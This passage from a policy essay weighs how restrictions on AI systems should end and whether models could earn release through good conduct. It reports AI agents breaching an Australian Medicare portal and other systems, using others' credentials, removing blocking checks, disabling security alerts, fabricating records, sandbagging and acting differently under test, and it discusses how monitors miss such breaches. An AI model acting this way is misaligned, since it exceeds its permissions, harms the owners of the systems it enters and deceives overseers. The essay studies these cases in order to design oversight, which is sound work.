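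The most serious objection is that a mistaken release may also be impossible to reverse. Someone who commits a crime after early termination does real harm, but the police can still arrest them. Salib and Goldstein mention that a capable AI system might copy itself across the internet. A developer that had mistakenly given the system network access might then be unable to restore the restriction.

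Salib and Goldstein accept that giving an AI system more freedom could make matters worse. A system might keep its bargains while it gained resources, then attack once it was too powerful to stop, whereas people might have defeated it earlier. They still expect rights to lower the overall risk, because in their model conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst, granting them would delay the conflict. But a developer that expects its safeguards to hold has no reason to think conflict is certain, and for that developer lifting the restriction adds a danger.

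Waiting may also harm an AI system less than a person. A person who spends three unnecessary years under supervision cannot get them back. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving copies of early systems so that people can benefit them later, which would separate the immediate need for safety from the question of fair treatment. It is uncertain whether running a stored copy years later would make up for the delay. If it would, developers have less reason to hurry to lift restrictions for the system's sake and more reason to keep the copy.

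End dates also create commercial pressure. Once a company has told customers that an agent will have internet access in July, staff who find a problem in June have to argue against a published date and the income expected from it. No study has tested this on AI restrictions, so it is an inference from the incentives. Helen Toner's preference for allowing enough time, rather than setting a fixed delay, would avoid this pressure. Defenders of end dates can reply that open-ended restrictions face commercial pressure too, and that the public can't see it. Publishing when the decision will be made, without promising its result, would address this.

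The remaining objection, that nobody owes anything to a system without interests, is correct. If today's models have no interests, they aren't owed an up-to-date justification for their restrictions. The case for reviewing those restrictions would be unaffected, because it rests on what people gain from review.

Assuming that the objection applies is also risky. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, if it produces any. A developer that runs thousands of copies would then repeat a mistake thousands of times. A periodic review is a precaution against that possibility that takes little effort, while releasing a dangerous system as a precaution could do serious harm.

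Even if AI systems have interests, those interests don't all favour release. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports Shulman's view that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare than human control. Restricting one system might therefore protect others.

### A date, a test or a review

The three kinds of end point would give different results for the same restriction. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent without live internet access from 1 January. The developer could set a date, so that access opens on 1 July whatever happens. It could set a test, so that access opens once outside assessors have tried and failed to get the agent to break out of a realistic copy of its environment. Or it could set a review, so that the restriction lapses on 1 July unless an independent panel renews it, with written reasons, for up to six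 months.

| What happens before July | Date | Test | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are ready in March | Access opens in July | Access opens in March | Access opens in July, or earlier if the panel can meet sooner |
| The safeguards are unfinished | Access opens anyway | The restriction continues | The panel renews it and explains why |
| The agent develops a new hacking skill in May | Access opens anyway | The result depends on whether the test covers that skill | The panel can consider the skill |
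| Nobody does any work on the safeguards | Access opens anyway | The restriction continues without limit | Access opens if nobody renews the restriction |

A fixed end date works poorly here because it ignores evidence about the agent. Caps on supervision also ignore evidence about the individual, but legislatures can defend them with studies suggesting that supervision stops helping after a year or two. Nobody has comparable evidence that an agent becomes safe to connect after six months. A date makes more sense for a restriction on the developer, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, because a mistake would do little harm and the company can pause again.

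Ending a restriction when a system passes a test ties the decision to evidence, but a convincing test is hard to build. Suppose live access is worth $10 million a month and a serious breakout would cost $5 billion. Ignoring other factors, access is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakout is below 10 million ÷ 5 billion, or 0.2 percent a month. If assessors see no breakout in *n* independent trials, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. They would need 1,500 trials without a breakout to get below 0.2 percent, and each trial would have to be as demanding as a month of real use.

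Both dollar figures are invented, but the example illustrates two problems. The developer shouldn't choose the pass mark, because it would receive the $10 million while other people would bear most of the $5 billion. The trials are evidence only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does outside one.

The review handles surprises best because people can consider facts that nobody foresaw. Its weakness is in the last row of the table, where a dangerous agent gets access because somebody missed a meeting. If an official forgets to renew an ordinary restriction, the mistake may last a few days, but the same lapse with this agent could be irreversible.

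The developer could avoid this by applying the deadline to its own permission to use the agent. If the panel had not met by 1 July, the agent would stay offline and the developer would have to stop running it until the review took place. This would give the developer a strong commercial reason to hold the review, and a missed deadline would not lift any restrictions. This rule is an inference from the arguments of the proposals discussed here, none of which includes it. OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews are weaker, because the company can keep using an unreviewed model at its current stage.

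An actual lapse would suit restrictions that a developer can restore the same day. A limit on how long an agent works unattended is a reasonable example, as long as monitoring continues. A developer could widen internet access in steps that are easier to reverse, first letting the system read a short list of approved sites and later letting it send data out. Each step could have its own test, and the panel would decide whether the results are good enough.

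Panels may get into the habit of renewing every restriction. Article 5.7 suggests requiring each renewal to list the missing evidence and what the developer has done to get it. A second renewal for the same reason, with no new work, would show that the developer was no longer treating the restriction as provisional. Panels would also need to see confidential material. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI inspector with full access that reports on a single question and then discards its memories, but a panel would first need grounds to trust the inspector.

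If end points are meant to benefit the systems themselves, a review every six months has a drawback. OpenAI's ban on live internet access applies to models in training, and a training run may finish before the first review. The next model would then start under the same ban, so no single model would reach the end of it. The review should therefore cover the practice of training offline as well as the particular model, and the panel should not restart the clock each time the developer gives a model a new name.

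Shutting down an agent because of a missed review could also harm its interests, if it has any, since shutdown is on the same list of possible harms as confinement. Preserving the agent's files would reduce that harm, because the developer could restart it after the panel met.

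## Could an AI system earn the end of a restriction by good conduct?

Good conduct alone is not a safe reason to end a restriction on an AI system today, though it could justify loosening one gradually. Missouri can credit a person for months of compliance because the person stays the same from month to month and an officer with little to gain from a clean record writes the reports. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months and keep the records themselves.

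### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figures and took unauthorised steps to reach non-public material. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and gained access to source code, internal files and credentials. OpenAI's models also entered systems at three other Australian agencies. The company says it found no evidence that the models reached individual patient records.

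Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It wrote to the agency on 10 September, but the message went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon.

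Under the Missouri Revised Statutes, a person loses the credit for the month in which a breach is reported, whenever the breach happened. If this rule had applied to this model, with OpenAI's security team as the supervising officer, the model would have earned credits for June and July, because nobody had noticed the breach, but not for August. The restriction would have ended about two weeks later than with a spotless record.

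Even that small penalty depended on luck. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while rechecking old runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it might never have found the breach otherwise.

### Who writes the record

A developer that reports its own model's breach is also reporting its own failure, unlike an officer in Missouri, who reports on someone else. In 2026, outsiders sometimes disclosed breaches first. Newsday reported that Hugging Face had announced the July intrusion, and said it suspected an AI agent, about a week before OpenAI said that the agents were its own. Earlier that year, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

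Victims can't be the only safeguard, because they may not notice either. The Australian government's own systems missed the Medicare breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will look into why.

A credit scheme could make reporting worse, because each reported breach would delay the access that the developer wants to sell. It would also penalize careful monitoring. If two models misbehave equally often, but one developer's monitors catch nine breaches in ten and the other's catch three in ten, the model with weaker monitoring would earn more credit.

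First reports can also be wrong. In a September email, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed them. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory breach reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI is now rechecking its agent tests back to November 2025, so it may find problems in months that now look clean.

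### What counts as a breach, and what it costs

In Missouri, a missed appointment and a new crime have the same effect on a month's credit, although Olsen and colleagues found that only the crime does much to predict later felonies. A rule for AI systems needs to distinguish between minor and serious violations from the start. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's auditing found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user. In another case, an agent told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

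It makes more sense to grade a breach by the harm the action could have done than by the motive behind it. The Slack case looks like a misunderstanding, but staff can only infer the model's motive from what it wrote, and the alerts were off either way.

Blocked attempts at misconduct should also count against a model. If a safeguard stops a model from using a stolen password and the attempt isn't recorded, the model gets credit for good conduct that was due to the safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how models would act without them.

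Some restrictions leave no chance to build a record of good conduct. A person on probation for theft walks past shops every day, so a year without stealing is some evidence of how they will behave later. A model without internet access can't attack a website, so a year without attacks is no evidence of what it would do if it had access.

Losing credit might discourage an AI system from further breaches, but that is as speculative as the effect of promising it release. The loss would certainly matter to the developer. As evidence about the system, a serious breach should count for far more than Missouri's usual two weeks, because one breach outweighed about 39 clean months in the two-group example.

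After a serious breach, the developer usually retrains the model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The result is partly a new system, so the earlier record, good or bad, counts for less. False alarms are another problem. In Missouri, a month with a violation report appears to earn no credit even if the court later finds that no violation took place. Officers write these reports one at a time, but automated monitors raise warnings in bulk, so a rule for AI systems would have to restore the credit when a warning turns out to be wrong.

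### Who can object

Missouri gives courts, the parole board and prosecutors time to act before a discharge, but no comparable body can review a developer's decision about its own model. The people with the best reason to object are often those whose systems the model has already entered. Services Australia would have had reason to object to any loosening in July, but it did not yet know about the breach. A right to object is therefore of little use without a duty to notify the people affected. An objection from the AI system itself would be as hard to weigh as its consent.

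### What a clean record reveals under watch

The two-group example, in which 24 clean months raised the chance that someone belongs to the steadier half from 50 to 73 percent, assumed that people behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If the riskier kind of AI system breaches in 5 percent of months when nobody is watching but in only 1.5 percent when somebody is, its chance of 24 clean months under watch is 0.985²⁴, or about 70 percent. The chance for the steadier kind is still 79 percent. The steadier kind therefore makes up 0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 0.70) of the clean records, or about 53 percent, so two years of perfect conduct raise the estimate by only three points. Reaching 73 percent would take about 195 clean months, or more than 16 years.

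Missed breaches similarly make a system's record weaker evidence, even if the system never changes its behaviour. If monitors catch only 30 percent of breaches, the recorded rate falls from 5 percent to 1.5 percent for the riskier kind of system and from 1 percent to 0.3 percent for the steadier kind.

| Riskier kind's breaches per month while watched | Breaches that monitors catch | Chance of the steadier kind after 24 clean months |
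|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | All | 73 percent |
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| 1.5 percent | All | 53 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 30 percent | 51 percent |
| 1 percent, the same as the steadier kind | All | 50 percent |

The rates are invented, and no developer has published real ones in this form. The difference between how a system behaves when watched and when unwatched matters most here, and developers have only begun to measure it.

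### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

AI models often behave differently in tests than in real use, though not always in the direction people fear. On 3 November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real Codex use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

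The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. But success depended less on whether a model recognised the test than on whether it correctly identified the test's purpose. When a model correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it mistook the test for a check on whether it would resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8 percent of the time. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real cases, and that six models are a small sample.

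It would be hard to base a credit scheme on this test, because a model with a poor score might behave well in use, and a good score might reflect a lucky guess. Models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test may help a developer decide which of two models to trust more, but the developer can't use it to set a pass mark for lifting a restriction.

A small outside experiment found a result closer to the usual fear, that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a test environment with a planted shortcut and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57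 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic also had an investigator examine transcripts of its automated audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and another model scored the findings. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the transcripts received a score meaning that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect on behaviour. The objection seems fair, because without an estimate nobody can tell how far to discount a clean audit.

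Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

The reward itself could make the problem worse. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a risk report in which Anthropic says a model might deliberately underperform on a test, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A credit scheme offers very similar rewards.

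#### Can anyone read the reasoning?

Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, which would help a great deal if the reasoning were complete. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks well enough to look as lawful as an honest one. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, trained two models to think through a rule against scheming before they acted. Covert actions, in which the model withheld or distorted task-relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other.

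That would be an excellent record in a credit scheme. But OpenAI warned that the models might have improved partly because they were better at recognising tests, and that the results relied on being able to read and trust their reasoning. More recent work supports that caution. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra performed below its ability on some work, usually without an obvious decision to do so in its reasoning, and that the monitors did not flag it. An OpenAI researcher adds that they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

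### Which system earns the credit?

A developer runs one model as many copies, or instances, and some of them last only as long as a single task. Credit for such an instance would be pointless, because it would be gone before any restriction ended.

A model judged as a whole would almost never earn a credit under Missouri's formula, even if each copy rarely breached its restrictions. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each independently breaches in 1 percent of months, like the steadier people on probation. The chance that all of them get through a month without a breach is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A rule for models has to account for how often breaches happen and how serious they are.

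Models also don't last long enough for Missouri's two-year minimum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November. At that pace, Anthropic would go through about nine versions in two years.

Passing credit down a line of models would solve this only if successors behaved like their predecessors. The two Fable versions reacted very differently to the same added sentence, although they came out only about ten weeks apart. OpenAI says the evidence behind its confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Mostly the developer's own record carries over, including how quickly it finds breaches and whether it reports them. That record could reasonably determine how often a panel reviews the developer's work, but it isn't evidence about a new model.

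Credit should go to a particular model with particular tools and safeguards, because a model's name is not a good guide either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic expects Fable's level of alignment to be similar to Mythos's. It makes sense to pool the evidence about the model itself. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so a clean record for a public version would have revealed little about it.

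Credit for good conduct should apply only to the kind of work in which the system earned it. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including broken tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated in graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot. It would have earned excellent credit in conversation. Yet when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had refused before. The line between two kinds of work may therefore depend on the wording of a prompt, which a person drawing up a credit scheme wouldn't think to check.

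### Is there better evidence than conduct?

Interpretability is the most promising reply to these doubts, because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation the way a good record does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring test awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and on inhibiting the internal representations of that awareness. Researchers could use inhibition to compare a model's conduct with and without test awareness. This would give the estimate that cheema asks for and replace the guess of 1.5 percent in the calculation with a measurement. The tools are still imperfect, and Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

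Audits help in a different way, because auditors actively look for misbehavior. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power and lets them change a task repeatedly until the model misbehaves. It also uses the failures they find to check whether its safeguards would catch them. Outsiders can do similar work. METR's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. Even so, Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because of recently discovered incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A conduct record should work this way, with new information about past conduct able to lower confidence in the present. Missouri's formula barely allows that.

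Developers can also grant narrow permissions and take them back. Letting a model read a short list of websites shows how it behaves with some access, which a total ban can't do. OpenAI has shown that it can withdraw a permission. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi credits it with taking its long-running model offline to build new safeguards. But a permission can only be withdrawn once somebody knows that something has gone wrong, and the Medicare breach went unrecorded for about 54 days. A sensible test for a new permission is whether the developer would accept everything the system could do with it before a breach is usually discovered.

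The strongest reply is that an AI system can produce evidence faster than a person on probation, who produces only one month of it per month. Running 195 copies of a model for one month would produce the 195 clean months that the harder version of the calculation requires. A developer with billions of runs can easily measure a difference between 1 and 1.5 percent.

This removes the problem of small samples but leaves two other problems. If the riskier kind of system behaves exactly like the steadier kind while it is watched, a million clean months leave the estimate at 50 percent. And copies that do the same job face the same temptations, so a thousand runs of one task are closer to a single observation than to a thousand. OpenAI notes that some failures are too rare to appear in routine use, and that its internal use reflects the work of its own researchers. The Medicare breach happened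 during those billions of runs, and nobody noticed it for almost eight weeks.

### What a workable rule would state

No developer or government has adopted a credit rule for AI systems, and nobody has tested one. The rule below is a proposal meant to fix the faults described above.

1. Credit belongs to one model, with a named set of tools and safeguards, for one kind of work. Retraining the model or changing its safeguards starts a new record.
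2. A breach is any action outside the system's permission, whether or not a safeguard blocked it. Reviewers grade it by the harm it could have done.
3. A breach counts from the day it happened, whenever anyone finds it. Credit stays provisional for a waiting period at least as long as the developer's slowest recent discovery.
4. Credit counts only while outside testers confirm that the monitors work. The testers plant breaches of their own and record how many the monitors catch and how fast.
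5. Hiding a breach, or reporting it late, costs the developer more than the breach would have.
6. A serious breach withdraws the permission at once and cancels the record. A minor one delays the next step, and a false alarm costs nothing.
7. The developer must notify anyone whose systems the model entered. They and the outside assessors can object before the next step.
8. Credit never ends a restriction by itself. It allows an independent panel to consider one more narrow permission, on evidence that must also include audits and interpretability.

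The fourth item is especially important. If testers plant 60 breaches and the monitors catch all of them, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the monitors miss fewer than 5 percent of similar breaches. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of breach, and a capable model may find a way to misbehave that no tester thought of.

Under this rule, the model would have lost far more than two weeks for the Medicare breach. June's credit would still have been provisional when OpenAI recorded the breach on 12 August, so the model would have lost that month along with the rest of its record. OpenAI would also have had to explain why it waited another four weeks to tell Services Australia.

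A three-month waiting period would have been long enough to catch the Medicare breach, but Fable 5.1 had a successor after about ten weeks. At that pace, no version's credit would become final before the version was replaced. A developer could solve this problem only by finding breaches faster. If testers confirmed that its monitors caught planted breaches within a day, and its searches of old runs kept finding no breaches more than a day old, the panel could shorten the waiting period to a week or so.
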